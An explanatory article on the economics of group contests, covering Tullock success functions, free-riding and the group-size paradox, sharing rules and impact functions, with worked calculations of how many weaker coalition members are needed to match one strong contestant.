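# Group Contests: Whether Coalitions of Weaker Players Can Offset One Strong Contestant

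## What a group contest is and how strength becomes a chance of winning

A group contest is a struggle for a prize in which at least one side consists of several people, firms or states, each of which decides how much effort to give. Wars between alliances, elections, lobbying campaigns and team sports are all group contests. In the lopsided case, one strong contestant faces a coalition of weaker ones, each with little chance of winning alone. The question is whether a large enough coalition can make up the difference, and how large it must be. This question arises for small states near a large one, for small firms facing a dominant competitor, and in the dispute over whether human institutions acting together could match a much more capable AI.

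A coalition offsets the strong contestant when it reaches parity, meaning that the two have equal chances of winning. A coalition at parity still loses half the time, so members who cannot risk losing even once need much better odds.

### Contestants, effort and ability

*The theory of contests* (Corchón, 2007) defines a contest by its contestants, the efforts open to them, a prize, a rule that turns efforts into chances of getting the prize, and a cost for each level of effort. Contestants compete for ownership of the prize rather than trading with one another. Effort is whatever a contestant spends to win, such as money, time or troops, and neither winners nor losers can get it back. In a lawsuit the effort is legal fees, and in a war it is the cost of raising an army. Effort can also be produced from many inputs. *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2012) gives the example of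 a sports team, whose "effort" on the day depends on coaching and years of training as well as on the players' exertions.

A contestant who values the prize at V and wins it with chance p has an expected payoff of p × V minus the cost of effort. More effort raises both p and the cost, so a self-interested contestant stops where one more unit would cost more than it adds to p × V. That point depends on everyone else's effort, so most theoretical work uses a Nash equilibrium, a set of efforts from which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

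Contestants can get different amounts of strength from the same effort. The ability ratio, A, is the strength the strong contestant gets from a unit of effort divided by the strength one coalition member gets from it. If A is 10, an hour of the strong contestant's work produces as much strength as ten hours of a member's. Some models instead make effort less costly for the strong contestant. *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015), a review of laboratory experiments, allows the cost of the same effort to differ between players. When costs are proportional to effort, the two descriptions are equivalent, because a contestant who gets ten times the strength from each unit of money pays a tenth as much for any given strength.

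### The Tullock contest success function

A contest success function is a formula that turns each side's strength into its chance of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock used the standard one in 1980 to study rent-seeking, which is spending to win a favour, such as a monopoly licence, that creates nothing new. It is perhaps the most studied function of its kind, according to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a survey of games about dividing resources between battlefields. Write X for the coalition's strength and Y for the strong contestant's. The coalition's chance of winning is then

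p = X^r / (X^r + Y^r)

and if neither side has any strength at all, each wins with probability one half.

The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest, or how much weight it gives to differences in strength. If a side with strength 2 faces a side with strength 1, the stronger side wins with probability 2/(2 + 1), or two times in three, when r = 1. When r = 3, it wins with probability 8/(8 + 1), or eight times in nine.

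It is often easier to think in odds. Dividing one side's chance by the other's gives (X/Y)^r, so doubling a side's strength multiplies its odds by 2^r. Taking logarithms makes the relation a straight line with slope r, which is the form in *Dividing the Spoils* (2026), a paper on how teams should spread prizes over a series of battles. The formula gives the weaker side these chances:

| Stronger side's advantage | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
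|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 48.8% | 47.6% | 42.9% |
| 2 to 1 | 41.4% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 10 to 1 | 24.0% | 9.1% | 0.1% |

At r = 0, strength makes no difference and each side has an even chance of winning. As r grows without limit, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches certainty, however small its lead. Economists call this limiting case an all-pay auction because the highest bidder takes the prize and everyone pays their bid.

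Jia and colleagues interpret r as a measure of noise. When r is low, luck, weather or a judge's whim can easily outweigh a difference in effort. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) borrows a military comparison from earlier work, in which conventional war has an exponent r above 1 and rewards the richer side, while guerrilla war has an r below 1 and favours the poorer. The comparison illustrates r but does not give its value for any particular war.

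Jia and colleagues describe a more exact explanation for the case r = 1, a model by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe in which firms pay for research trials and the firm with the best idea wins the patent. If every trial is an independent draw from the same pool of possible ideas, each trial is equally likely to produce the best one. A firm's chance of winning is then its share of all the trials, which is the Tullock function with r = 1. Ten small laboratories with one trial each therefore have the same combined chance as one large laboratory with ten.

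Many models assume that r is no greater than 1 because above that value there may be no Nash equilibrium in which each player chooses one level of effort with certainty. Their results are therefore more reliable for fairly noisy contests than for those in which the stronger side nearly always wins.

### Why this formula

A real war or lawsuit may not follow the Tullock function, but theorists can show which general conditions lead to it, so that a reader who rejects the formula knows which condition to reject. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) did this for contests between individuals, and *Group contest success functions* (Münster, 2009) extended the work to groups.

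Hausken (2016), in *Axiomatization of Group Contest Success Functions*, restates Münster's axioms, which require that the groups' chances of winning add up to one and that more effort by any member raises the group's chance, unless it is already certain to win. They also require that if some groups drop out, the remaining groups keep the same chances relative to one another, and the efforts of the absent groups no longer count. These conditions imply that each group's chance is its own score divided by the sum of all the groups' scores, where a score depends only on the efforts of that group's members. If we also require that multiplying everybody's effort by the same number leaves the chances unchanged, then doubling every effort inside a group must multiply its score by 2^r, where the exponent r is the same for all groups. These results do not determine how the members' efforts combine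 into the score.

The condition about groups dropping out is the debatable one. Corchón gives a counterexample from a football league of three teams. Team 1 does better than Team 2 in their two matches, and Team 2 beats Team 3 twice. Team 1 either wins both its matches against Team 3 or loses both, with equal probability. On points, Team 1 and Team 2 therefore each win the league half the time. Without Team 3, Team 1 wins every time, although the condition implies that their chances should stay equal. The counterexample needs a third contestant, so it matters little when a coalition stays united against a single opponent, but it would matter more if the coalition split into rival camps.

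In another family of formulas, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two strengths rather than their ratio, so a lead of 100 to 90 is safer than a lead of 10 to 9. Under the Tullock function, both leads give the same chance of winning. Jia and colleagues also describe versions that allow a draw, which may suit a coalition that only needs to avoid defeat. The choice of formula affects how much a shortfall in strength lowers a side's chance of winning, but it does not move the parity point if the formula treats both sides alike, because equal strengths then give equal chances.

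### From a member's effort to the coalition's chance

The Tullock function takes each side's strength as its input, and a coalition's strength depends on its members' separate decisions. In Sheremeta's general model, each member first chooses an effort. An impact function then combines these efforts into the group's strength, most simply by adding them up, though in some contests the weakest or best member's effort determines it. Finally, the contest success function turns strength into a chance of winning.

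A coalition can fall short at any of these points. Allies may send fewer troops than they could, the troops may be unable to fight under one command, or the combined army may match its enemy in strength and still lose. A single strong contestant has no efforts to combine and no allies to leave the work to, an advantage that the ability ratio does not measure.

### Public prizes, private prizes and free-riding

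How much a member gives depends on what winning would bring that member. A public prize benefits every member of the winning group in full. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, use the example of cities competing to host an airport. If a city wins, its residents all have an airport nearby, and one resident's gain from the new jobs and trade does not use up another's. (Their own interest is in the residents who would suffer from the noise and may try to spoil their city's bid.)

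A group that wins a private prize, such as cash, has to divide it among its members, and the rule for dividing it affects how hard they work. *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* describes a widely used rule, due to Shmuel Nitzan, under which members split part of the prize equally and the rest in proportion to each member's effort. A member who makes no effort gets nothing if the whole prize is split in proportion to effort, but gets as much as anyone else if it is split equally.

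Free-riding means putting in less effort because other members' efforts also serve one's own interest. The classic account is by the economist Mancur Olson, whose entry *collective action* (2008) in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics gives the example of farmers who would all profit from a tariff on imports of their crop. A farm organisation lobbies for the tariff and asks each farmer for dues. Each farmer will get the higher price whether or not he has paid, and his dues alone are very unlikely to decide whether the tariff passes. If he thinks only of his own income, he keeps his money, and his neighbours can reason the same way.

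*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argues that members of a large group contribute too little even when they all agree on the common good and how to get it. Suppose that four allies each value a public prize at 100, and that one more unit of effort from any of them would raise their chance of winning by two percentage points at a cost of 5 to that ally. The extra unit is worth 8 to the four together but only 2 to the ally who provides it, so no single ally will make the effort. A lone contestant who valued the prize at 400 would make it, because the full gain of 8 would exceed the cost.

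Olson used the term "public good" more broadly than the definition of a public prize given above. He required only that members cannot feasibly keep one another from sharing in the good, not that it stay undiminished as more people share it. A sum of money that a group must split equally among its members would meet his definition, although each share shrinks as the group grows. This distinction matters for the group-size paradox, the claim that larger groups can be less effective than smaller ones because free-riding grows with size. In *Contests between Groups* (Beviá and Corchón, 2024), the claim holds or fails depending on whether the prize is public or private and on the cost of effort.

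### The benchmark with fixed effort

In the simplest calculation, there is no free-riding. Each of the n coalition members gives exactly one unit of effort, as does the strong contestant, and the members' efforts add up without loss. The coalition's strength is then n and the strong contestant's is A, so the coalition's odds of winning are (n/A)^r. These odds are even exactly when n = A, whatever the value of r. Ten members therefore match an opponent ten times as able as each of them, whether the contest is noisy or decisive.

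On either side of that point, decisiveness greatly affects the coalition's chance of winning. Against A = 10, a coalition of five wins one time in three at r = 1 and one time in nine at r = 3. To win nine times out of ten, a coalition needs odds of 9, which takes 90 members at r = 1 but only 21 at r = 3. Decisiveness also changes how much each new member adds. At r = 1, the first member adds 9.1 percentage points to the chance of winning and the tenth adds 2.6. At r = 3, the first adds 0.1 points and the tenth adds 7.8, so early joiners achieve almost nothing until others follow.

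The result also depends on where the advantage enters the formula. Here A multiplies effort before the exponent is applied. Jia and colleagues and *Dividing the Spoils* both include versions in which a separate weight favours one side after the exponent is applied, as when a judge leans towards one party. If that weight is 8 to 1, the group needs eight members for parity at r = 1 but only two at r = 3. The weight is therefore equivalent to an eightfold advantage in ability only when r = 1.

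The benchmark result depends mostly on the assumption that effort is fixed. If members give on average half as much effort as the strong contestant, parity takes twice as many of them, because n has to equal A multiplied by the strong contestant's effort and divided by the average member's. The benchmark rules this out by giving nobody a choice of effort. It also adds the members' efforts together, which assumes they can be combined without difficulty.

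## Free-riding and whether larger groups are weaker

In the fixed-effort benchmark, ten members match an opponent ten times as able because each member gives as much effort as the opponent does. Self-interested members will usually give less, and the shortfall may grow as the coalition gets larger. If it grows fast enough, adding members will not strengthen the coalition and may even weaken it.

### The argument for small groups

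The economist Vilfredo Pareto gave an early version of the argument, which *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) quotes at length. He considered a measure that would cost each of a thousand people one franc and bring one person a thousand francs. The beneficiary will work hard for it, while each of the thousand has only a franc to lose and will barely resist. Pareto expected the beneficiary to win, although both sides have the same total at stake.

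Olson generalized this point, writing that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". According to Pecorino's (2025) summary in *Group size paradox*, Olson concluded that concentrated interests tend to beat diffuse ones in politics because they are better at taking political action on their own behalf.

Esteban and Ray find two reasons behind the claim. A member of a large group sees less effect from holding back, and if the group has to divide the prize, each member also gets a smaller share. Only the first reason applies to a public prize. Many economists after Olson therefore came to believe that large groups do worse than small ones when competing for private prizes and better when competing for public ones.

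Both reasons concern the effort of a single member, but a group's chance of winning depends on its total effort. If each member of a group of 100 gives a fifth as much as each member of a group of ten, the larger group still produces twice as much effort. The paradox holds only if effort per member falls proportionally faster than the number of members rises.

Esteban and Ray also mention familiar facts that fit the paradox badly. Rulers have long tried to divide their opponents, which would be a mistake if small groups resisted more effectively. Lobbies for pensions or health benefits tend to appeal to broad categories of people, whereas Olson's argument implies that the very poorest should form their own lobby and exclude everyone slightly better off. This evidence is only suggestive, since a lobby may be broad because politicians count its votes, regardless of how much its members contribute.

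### Constant costs

The simplest model with free choice of effort has a public prize, decisiveness r = 1, members whose efforts add up, and a constant cost of 1 per unit of effort. A member who values the prize at v gives more effort as long as one more unit raises the expected prize by more than 1. With X for the coalition's strength and Y for the opponent's, Baik and Lee write the stopping point as

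v × Y / (X + Y)² = 1

This equation, called a first-order condition, includes the group's total effort X but not the number of members. If a newcomer joins and gives one unit, the total becomes too high for the others, so together they cut back by one unit. Suppose a group of two competes with a group of fifty, and everyone is equally able and values the prize at 100. The condition holds for both groups when each produces 25 units in total, so each wins half the time. Cheikbossian and Fayat (2018, *Group Size, Collective Action and Complementarities in Efforts*) credit this result to Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg (1990, *Rent-seeking for pure public goods*).

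When members are identical, the condition does not determine how they divide the effort. One member of the fifty could give all 25 units, or each could give half a unit. When members value the prize differently, those differences determine who contributes. A unit of effort raises the group's chance equally whoever provides it, so the condition can hold for only one value of v.

Suppose three group members value the prize at 100, 60 and 20, and face an equally able opponent who also values it at 100. The first member gives 25 units and stops. One more unit would then raise the group's chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 0.6 to the second member and 0.2 to the third. Both amounts are less than the unit they would give up, so they give nothing. Baik (2001) studied contests of this type in *Effort Levels in Contests*, first published in 1993. Nitzan and Ueda (2016), in *Selective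 Incentives and Intra-Group Heterogeneity in Collective Contests*, credit Baik with showing that only the members with the highest valuation contribute.

The member who values the prize most can end up worse off than the others. In the example, the first member spends 25 on an even chance of a prize worth 100, for an expected payoff of 25. The second spends nothing and has the same chance of a prize worth 60, for an expected payoff of 30. Olson called this "exploitation of the great by the small". Relying on one contributor also makes the group fragile. If the first member could contribute only 10, the second would add about 4, and the group's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 37.5%.

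Contrary to Olson's claim, larger groups are no weaker than small ones when costs are constant and the prize is public. But they fall further short of what they could achieve by acting together. If the fifty members acted as one person who valued the prize at 5,000, they would win 50 times out of 51 instead of half the time.

Olson's claim holds in full when costs are constant and the group splits a private prize equally. Cheikbossian and Fayat imagine two departments of a company competing for a bonus. In their model, a department's chance of winning falls as its size grows, and a department of twenty facing a department of five wins one time in five.

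### Rising costs

Constant costs are a special case. Esteban and Ray let each further unit of effort cost more than the last, which is enough to reverse the paradox for many prizes. The relevant measure is cost curvature, a, the percentage by which the cost of one more unit rises when effort rises by one per cent. It is 0 for the constant costs above and 1 for quadratic costs, where doubling effort doubles the cost of the next unit and quadruples the total cost.

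In their model, several groups each want a different outcome, such as a hospital, a library or a museum on the same site. The members of a group are identical and decide separately how much effort to give. A group's chance of winning, p, is its share of all the effort that the groups make, T. If it wins, each member receives a benefit w, which consists of a public part and an equal share of a private part. The first-order condition is

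(1 − p) × w / T = cost of one more unit of effort

The left side is what a member gains from one more unit of effort. It is larger when the prize is worth more to each member, and smaller when the group is already likely to win or total effort in the contest is high.

To see what size does, suppose that a group grows by one per cent and that its total effort, and so its chance of winning, stays the same for the moment. Each member now gives one per cent less, so the cost of one more unit falls by a per cent. The benefit w falls too, because the private part has to go round more people. If the public part makes up a fraction s of what a member would receive, w falls by (1 − s) per cent. When the cost falls by more than the benefit, another unit of effort is worth more than it costs, and the members give more until the group's chance has risen. Esteban and Ray's condition for a larger group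 to win more often is therefore

s ≥ 1 − a

They call s the perceived share of publicness, and it depends on both the prize and the size of the group. Suppose that victory brings every member a public benefit worth 10 and the group 100 in cash to split equally. In a group of 10, each member would get 10 in cash, so s is 0.5. In a group of 100, each would get 1, so s is 0.91. If a is 0.2, the condition requires s to be at least 0.8, which it reaches at 40 members. The group therefore becomes less likely to win as it grows from 10 members to 40, and more likely to win as it grows beyond that. If a is 0.5, growth raises its chance of winning from 10 members onwards.

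When a is at least 1, the condition holds for every prize. With exactly quadratic costs, a larger group is more likely to win if any part of the prize is public, and size makes no difference if the prize is wholly private. With steeper costs, the larger group has the advantage even if the prize is wholly private. Each member of a larger group still gives less effort, but the group's numbers more than make up for it.

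"Larger groups win more often" could mean that the larger of two groups in the same contest has the better chance, or that one group's chance improves when it grows and its rivals adjust their efforts. Esteban and Ray prove that their condition is sufficient for both. The second is the relevant one for a coalition deciding whether to recruit.

### Winning more often and gaining less

A better chance of winning does not always leave a group's members better off. Esteban and Ray prove that members of larger groups have higher expected payoffs than members of smaller ones when the prize is wholly public, and lower expected payoffs when it is wholly private, whatever the cost curvature.

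For example, suppose a group of eight competes with one equally able person for 100 in cash, with r = 1 and a = 2. The group wins two times in three. After the cost of effort, each member expects about 8.2, while the lone opponent expects 25.9. If the group grew to 27 members, it would win three times in four, but each member would expect only about 2.8. The original eight would be better off without the recruits, even though the recruits would make the group stronger.

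This difference between winning and gaining may help explain which groups choose to fight. Mayoral and Ray (2022), in *Groups in conflict*, compared the sizes of ethnic groups around the world with the share of years between 1960 and 2006 that each spent in armed conflict. They found no significant relation overall. But when they accounted for what was at stake, larger groups fought less where their homelands held more oil, a proxy for a private prize, and more where citizens lacked political and civil rights, a proxy for a public one.

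In Mayoral and Ray's model, a leader on each side sets everyone's effort, so there is no free-riding. With quadratic costs, a group with 10% of the population wins a fight over a private prize one time in four. The group usually loses, but a one-in-four chance of the whole prize is good compared with the tenth it would get if the prize were divided equally among all citizens. The data fit this account of who fights, but they do not directly test the group-size paradox because they show how often groups fought rather than how often they won.

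### How many weak members match one strong contestant

Esteban and Ray compare groups of equally able people, but the same kind of first-order condition also gives the number of weak members needed to match one strong contestant. The calculation below is an original application of the theory, not a published result.

Suppose the strong contestant and every coalition member value a public prize at V. Each member chooses effort independently, and the members' efforts add up. Everyone has the same cost function, with marginal cost x^a at effort x. Let y be the strong contestant's effort, so that Y = A × y, where A is the ability ratio.

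Under the Tullock function, one per cent more strength raises either side's chance of winning by r × p × (1 − p) percentage points. The strong contestant gains that much by working one per cent harder. If one of n members does the same, the coalition's strength rises by only 1/n of one per cent, so the member gains an nth as much. The two first-order conditions are

y^(1+a) = V × r × p × (1 − p)

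x^(1+a) = V × r × p × (1 − p) / n

Dividing one by the other shows that each member gives y / n^(1/(1+a)). The coalition's total effort is n times that, or y × n^(a/(1+a)), and its odds of winning are

(n^(a/(1+a)) / A)^r

The odds are even when n = A^((1+a)/a). If the members could coordinate fully and choose the efforts that are best for all of them together, each would give as much as the strong contestant, and parity would take n = A members, as in the fixed-effort benchmark. If instead the prize is private, is worth V in total to either side, and goes to the members in equal shares, the odds without coordination are (n^((a−1)/(a+1)) / A)^r. When the strong contestant is ten times as able as each member, parity requires the following numbers, rounded up:

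| Cost curvature (a) | Public prize, full coordination | Public prize, no coordination | Private prize split equally, no coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 | No number is enough |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No number is enough |
| 2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 22 | 100 |

With constant costs and r = 1, the coalition wins a public prize one time in eleven, whether it has one member or ten thousand. With a private prize, extra members weaken the coalition if a is below 1 and have no effect if a equals 1.

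We can check the case with 100 members numerically, using V = 100, r = 1 and a = 1. The strong contestant gives 5 units of effort and each member gives 0.5, so both sides have a strength of 50. A member who doubled their effort would raise their expected prize by 0.25 and their effort cost by 0.375, while one who stopped would lower them by 0.25 and 0.125. If the strong contestant raised its effort to 6 units, its expected prize would rise by 4.5 and its effort cost by 5.5. If it cut its effort to 4 units, they would fall by 5.6 and 4.5. Nobody gains from any of these changes. In the special case of two equally able sides with r = 1, the formulas also match those that Cheikbossian and Fayat derive.

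In this example both sides bear the same total cost, 12.5. The coalition matches the strength of an opponent with ten times the ability because it spreads the work over a hundred people, each of whom stops while the marginal cost of effort is still low. When marginal cost is constant (a = 0), spreading the work saves nothing, so numbers do not help.

Free-riding also makes a wide gap in ability much harder to close. If the strong contestant is 100 times as able as each member, a coordinated coalition needs 100 members for parity, while an uncoordinated one with quadratic costs needs 10,000. To win nine times out of ten at r = 1 against an opponent ten times as able, the uncoordinated coalition needs 8,100 members, compared with 90 in the benchmark.

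The number of members needed for parity also depends on how much each side values the prize. With quadratic costs, parity takes 100 members when both sides value the prize equally, 25 when each member values it four times as highly as the strong contestant does, and 400 when the strong contestant values it four times as highly as each member does. The decisiveness r doesn't affect the parity number, but the derivation, like many contest models, is reliable only when r is at most 1.

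### Which costs are realistic

Cost curvature depends partly on what members contribute. Esteban and Ray first consider money. If people could borrow without limit at a fixed interest rate, each extra unit of money would cost them the same, and a would be 0. Lenders seldom allow this, especially if they suspect the loan will pay for lobbying. Members then have to cut their own spending, and as they give more, they give up things that matter more to them.

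Each extra hour a person gives is harder to spare than the last, because a day has only 24 hours, and this is true however easily people can borrow money. Poorer people are more likely to give time than money, and they find it harder to borrow. Esteban and Ray therefore expect broad groups to form in disputes over welfare or job training, and narrow ones in disputes over tax cuts or tariffs, where wealthy participants can pay instead of giving their time.

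These are good reasons to doubt that a is 0, but they do not establish its value. That value matters because a coalition seeking a public prize against an opponent ten times as able needs 1,000 members at a = 0.5 and 32 at a = 2. Two other assumptions, that efforts simply add up and that people care only about their own payoffs, may make large groups look weaker than they are. Cheikbossian and Fayat find that larger groups gain an extra advantage when members' efforts complement one another. Sheremeta reports that larger groups won more often in laboratory experiments, even where theory predicted otherwise. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* describes groups of up to 100 people that provided a public good as well as small groups did.

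The calculation above also favours the coalition by assuming that the strong contestant's costs rise as steeply as each member's, which makes it expensive for the strong contestant to do all its work alone. A large firm or a rich state may instead be able to buy more effort at a constant price. Suppose that each unit of effort costs the strong contestant 1, while the members still have quadratic costs. With V = 100 and r = 1, the coalition then needs 2,500 members for parity instead of 100. This number rises in proportion to the value of the prize, because a larger prize leads members to exert more effort, which raises their marginal cost, while the strong contestant's marginal cost stays the same.

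### Rewarding members for their effort

Olson proposed countering free-riding with selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on what each member does. For a private prize, the obvious selective incentive is to divide it by effort instead of equally. Nitzan (1991) examined how the choice of sharing rule affects spending on a contest, and in later work he and Kaoru Ueda let each group choose its own mixture of the two rules.

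Rewarding effort can make a large difference. In the earlier example of an opponent who is ten times as able, with quadratic costs, r = 1 and a cash prize, no number of members is enough for parity under equal shares, but 51 are enough if they divide all the cash in proportion to effort. However, they would all be better off if everyone worked slightly less, because part of each member's effort goes into taking a larger share from the others.

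*Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* gives a formula for the best mix of equal sharing and sharing by effort. When the prize is wholly private and members value it in proportion to the cash they get, the fraction that a group should divide by effort equals its chance of losing. A group with an even chance would therefore share half the prize equally and half by effort. A stronger group should share more of it equally, since it has less to gain from extra effort. With this rule, the coalition in the example reaches parity at 100 members when a = 1 and at 32 when a = 2, the same numbers as for a public prize without coordination. More generally, Nitzan and Ueda prove that when groups can choose their sharing rules, differ only in size, and compete for a prize that is at least partly public, the larger group always has the better chance of winning.

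A group cannot divide a public prize according to each member's effort, but it can share the costs of that effort. In Nitzan and Ueda's 2016 model, the group reimburses members for some or all of the cost of their effort and splits the bill equally. With full reimbursement, a member of a coalition of ten pays only a tenth of the cost of any extra effort. This exactly offsets the incentive to free-ride that arises because nine tenths of the benefit goes to others. Identical members then choose the efforts that are best for the group, and ten of them can match an opponent ten times as able.

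Either remedy requires that the group can observe effort and commit to a rule before the contest begins. Nitzan and Ueda suspect that the group-size paradox is more likely to appear where groups cannot commit and members compete with one another for the prize after the group wins it.

Unequal stakes cause a further difficulty. If members are equally able and have the same rising marginal costs, they produce a given total at the lowest cost by each doing the same amount of work, but those who value the prize more will do more. Nitzan and Ueda show that no single cost-sharing rule can correct this, because an incentive strong enough to motivate the less interested members makes the keenest ones overwork. The group would need a different rule for each member, based on how much that member values winning, but in their model members do not know one another's valuations.

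## How members' efforts combine into group strength

Whether numbers help a coalition depends on its impact function, the rule that combines members' efforts. If efforts add up, as when members pay into a fund, a coalition seeking a public prize with quadratic costs and no coordination needs 100 members to match an opponent ten times as able. In many tasks, efforts do not add up. A hundred people are worse than one at keeping a secret, and a hundred mediocre designs for a bridge cannot be combined into a good one.

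### Three impact functions

The economist Jack Hirshleifer contrasted three such rules in a 1983 article, *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*. Under summation, a group's strength is the total of its members' efforts. A lobbying fund is a simple example, because a dollar buys the same advertising no matter which member contributed it.

Under the weakest-link rule, a group's strength is the lowest effort of any member. Chowdhury and Topolyan's *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* gives the example of firms in several countries that secretly fix prices together. If investigators catch one firm, they uncover the whole cartel, so the most careless firm determines how well the secret is kept.

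Under the best-shot rule, a group's strength is the highest effort of any member. The competition authorities investigating that cartel are an example, since proof found by any one of them solves the case for all. *Top guns may not fire* (Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta, 2013) mentions fourball golf, where two partners each play their own ball and only the better score counts.

The way a group organises its work can determine which rule applies. In Chowdhury and Topolyan's examples, a firm that sets several research teams to work on the same product in parallel will use the best result. If the firm instead passes one project along a chain of specialised teams, the worst team determines the quality of the result. Security agencies that divide a country between them come closer to summation, because each covers an area the others do not.

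If ten members each give one unit of effort, the group's strength is 10 under summation and 1 under either of the other rules. The fixed-effort benchmark therefore holds only for summation.

### Who does the work

Members who choose their own effort respond differently to each rule. In the earlier example, three members value a public prize at 100, 60 and 20 and face an equally able opponent who values it at 100, with constant costs and r = 1. Under summation, only the member who values the prize at 100 contributes, and the coalition wins half the time.

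Under the weakest-link rule, any effort above the lowest is wasted, so in equilibrium every member gives the same amount, as Dongryul Lee showed in 2012. Nobody can leave the work to others, because a member who gives one unit less makes the whole group one unit weaker. But the least interested member sets the limit. In the example, the third member will give at most 2.8 units. The other two would be willing to give more, but it wouldn't help, and the coalition wins one time in six. If the task could be done without the third member, the remaining two would win 37.5% of the time.

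Giving 2.8 units each is the best of many possible outcomes. If every member expects the others to give one unit, one unit is the most worth giving, and the coalition wins one time in ten. Any common level up to 2.8 is an equilibrium for the same reason. Members should reach 2.8 if they can talk and change their efforts together, but they may get stuck well below it if they distrust one another.

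Under the best-shot rule, only the highest effort in a group counts, so a second contributor's effort is wasted. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that at most one member of each group is active in equilibrium. There is always an equilibrium in which the active member is the one who values the prize most. There may also be equilibria they call perverse, in which that member does nothing and someone who values the prize less exerts the effort.

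| Impact function | Who gives effort | Coalition's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | First member, 25 units | 50% |
| Weakest-link | All three, up to 2.8 units each | Up to 16.7% |
| Best-shot, usual equilibrium | First member, 25 units | 50% |
| Best-shot, perverse equilibrium | Second member, 14.1 units | 37.5% |

In the last row, if the first member stepped in, his best contribution would be about 25 units, which would raise the coalition's chance from 37.5% to 51.6%. That gain is worth 14.1 to him, less than the 25 units he would give, so he stays out. Under summation, he could have added 11 units to the second member's 14 and reached nearly the same strength, which would have been worthwhile. Under best-shot, the second member's units don't add to his, so he would have to give the full amount himself. Staying out gives him an expected payoff of 37.5, compared with 25 in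 the usual equilibrium.

The third member cannot be the one doing the work in a perverse equilibrium, because she would give so little effort that the first member would gain by taking over. Such equilibria exist only when the member doing the work values the prize enough.

Chowdhury and colleagues use this result to explain why a strong country or firm might join a best-shot alliance. In the usual equilibrium, the strong member exerts all the effort, and its partners benefit while it gains nothing it could not have had alone. It benefits from joining only if a partner might exert the effort instead.

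With several possible equilibria, members may also misjudge who will act. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2026), in *Entry and disclosure in group contests*, study best-shot contests, where the group with the best single performance wins for certain. People decide whether to take part without knowing how much anyone else values winning. If participants learn nothing more before choosing their effort, each holds back in the hope that a keener member of the group will act. If they learn who else in their own group is taking part and how much each of them values the prize, the keenest can go ahead and the rest can stand aside. Boosey and colleagues prove that this disclosure raises expected investment, with the keenest member of each group investing more on average than all the participants together did without it. Telling everyone about the rival groups as well can raise or lower expected investment.

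### Between summation and weakest-link

Most teamwork lies somewhere between these rules. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2010), in *Group Contests with Complementarities in Efforts*, point to specialised military units and to researchers who each take one part of a project. One person's work can partly replace another's, but not perfectly. They write the group's strength as

X = (x₁^γ + x₂^γ + … + xₙ^γ)^(1/γ)

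where x₁ to xₙ are the members' efforts and γ is their substitutability. At γ = 1 this is summation. As γ falls, members need each other more, and as it goes to minus infinity, X approaches the lowest effort. Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, function.

When γ is below 1, either every member of the group contributes effort or none does, unlike under summation, where there is a lone contributor. This is because an idle member's first small contribution is worth a great deal. In the example with valuations of 100, 60 and 20, the members' shares of total effort are 71%, 26% and 3% at γ = 0.5, and they approach a third each as γ falls towards minus infinity.

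To find the parity number, suppose that n identical members and one strong contestant all value a public prize at V, that each unit of effort costs 1, and that r = 1. The strong contestant's first-order condition gives its effort as y = V × p × (1 − p), where p is the coalition's chance of winning. If one member raises their effort by 1 per cent, the coalition's strength rises by 1/n per cent, the same as when efforts are simply added. Each member therefore contributes y/n, so the coalition's total effort is y for any n and any γ.

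The difference lies in what that effort produces. When n members each give y/n, the function turns their efforts into a strength of n^(1/γ) × y/n, which equals y × n^((1−γ)/γ). The strong contestant's strength is A × y, so the coalition's odds of winning are

n^((1−γ)/γ) / A

Kolmar and Rommeswinkel derive the same expression for two groups of equally able people, and the ability ratio A is an addition here. The odds are even when n = A^(γ/(1−γ)), which gives the following numbers, rounded up:

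| Substitutability (γ) | Members for parity, A = 10 | Members for parity, A = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 0.8 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 2/3 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 10 |

At γ = 1/3, four people match an opponent ten times as able as each of them, although they free-ride and their total effort is no greater than the opponent's.

### The reward for dividing work

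That result comes from an assumption built into the function, that a group is stronger when more people share the same total effort. At γ = 0.5, one person who gives ten units of effort produces a strength of 10, while ten people who give one unit each produce a strength of 100. The function does not reduce free-riding, since total effort stays the same.

Some contests do favor larger groups in this way. Cheikbossian and Fayat mention the 2016 candlelight protests against South Korea's president, whose force depended on how many people gathered at the same place and time. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2011), in *Technological Determinants of the Group-Size Paradox*, compare 10,000 people demonstrating for ten hours with 100,000 demonstrating for one. Both crowds spend a total of 100,000 hours, but the larger one may get far more press attention.

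That paper separates two properties that the 2010 function ties together. Group-size bias is the change in strength when a group spreads the same total effort over more people. Returns to scale are the change in strength when the same members all increase their efforts in proportion. If there is no group-size bias and doubling everyone's effort exactly doubles the group's strength, adding an identical member does not change the group's chance of winning. Against a stronger opponent, the coalition's odds are 1/A for any number of members. This holds for every value of γ, so members' need for one another's work does not by itself make a large group stronger.

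Rising costs of effort also reward a group for dividing its work, and Kolmar and Rommeswinkel show that Esteban and Ray's model is mathematically equivalent to one with constant costs and a different impact function. This equivalence explains why summation with quadratic costs and the CES function at γ = 2/3 with constant costs both require 100 members for parity when A is 10. When costs are quadratic and γ is 2/3, the two effects combine. The odds become n^(1/γ − 1/(1+a)) / A, where a is the cost curvature, and ten members are enough.

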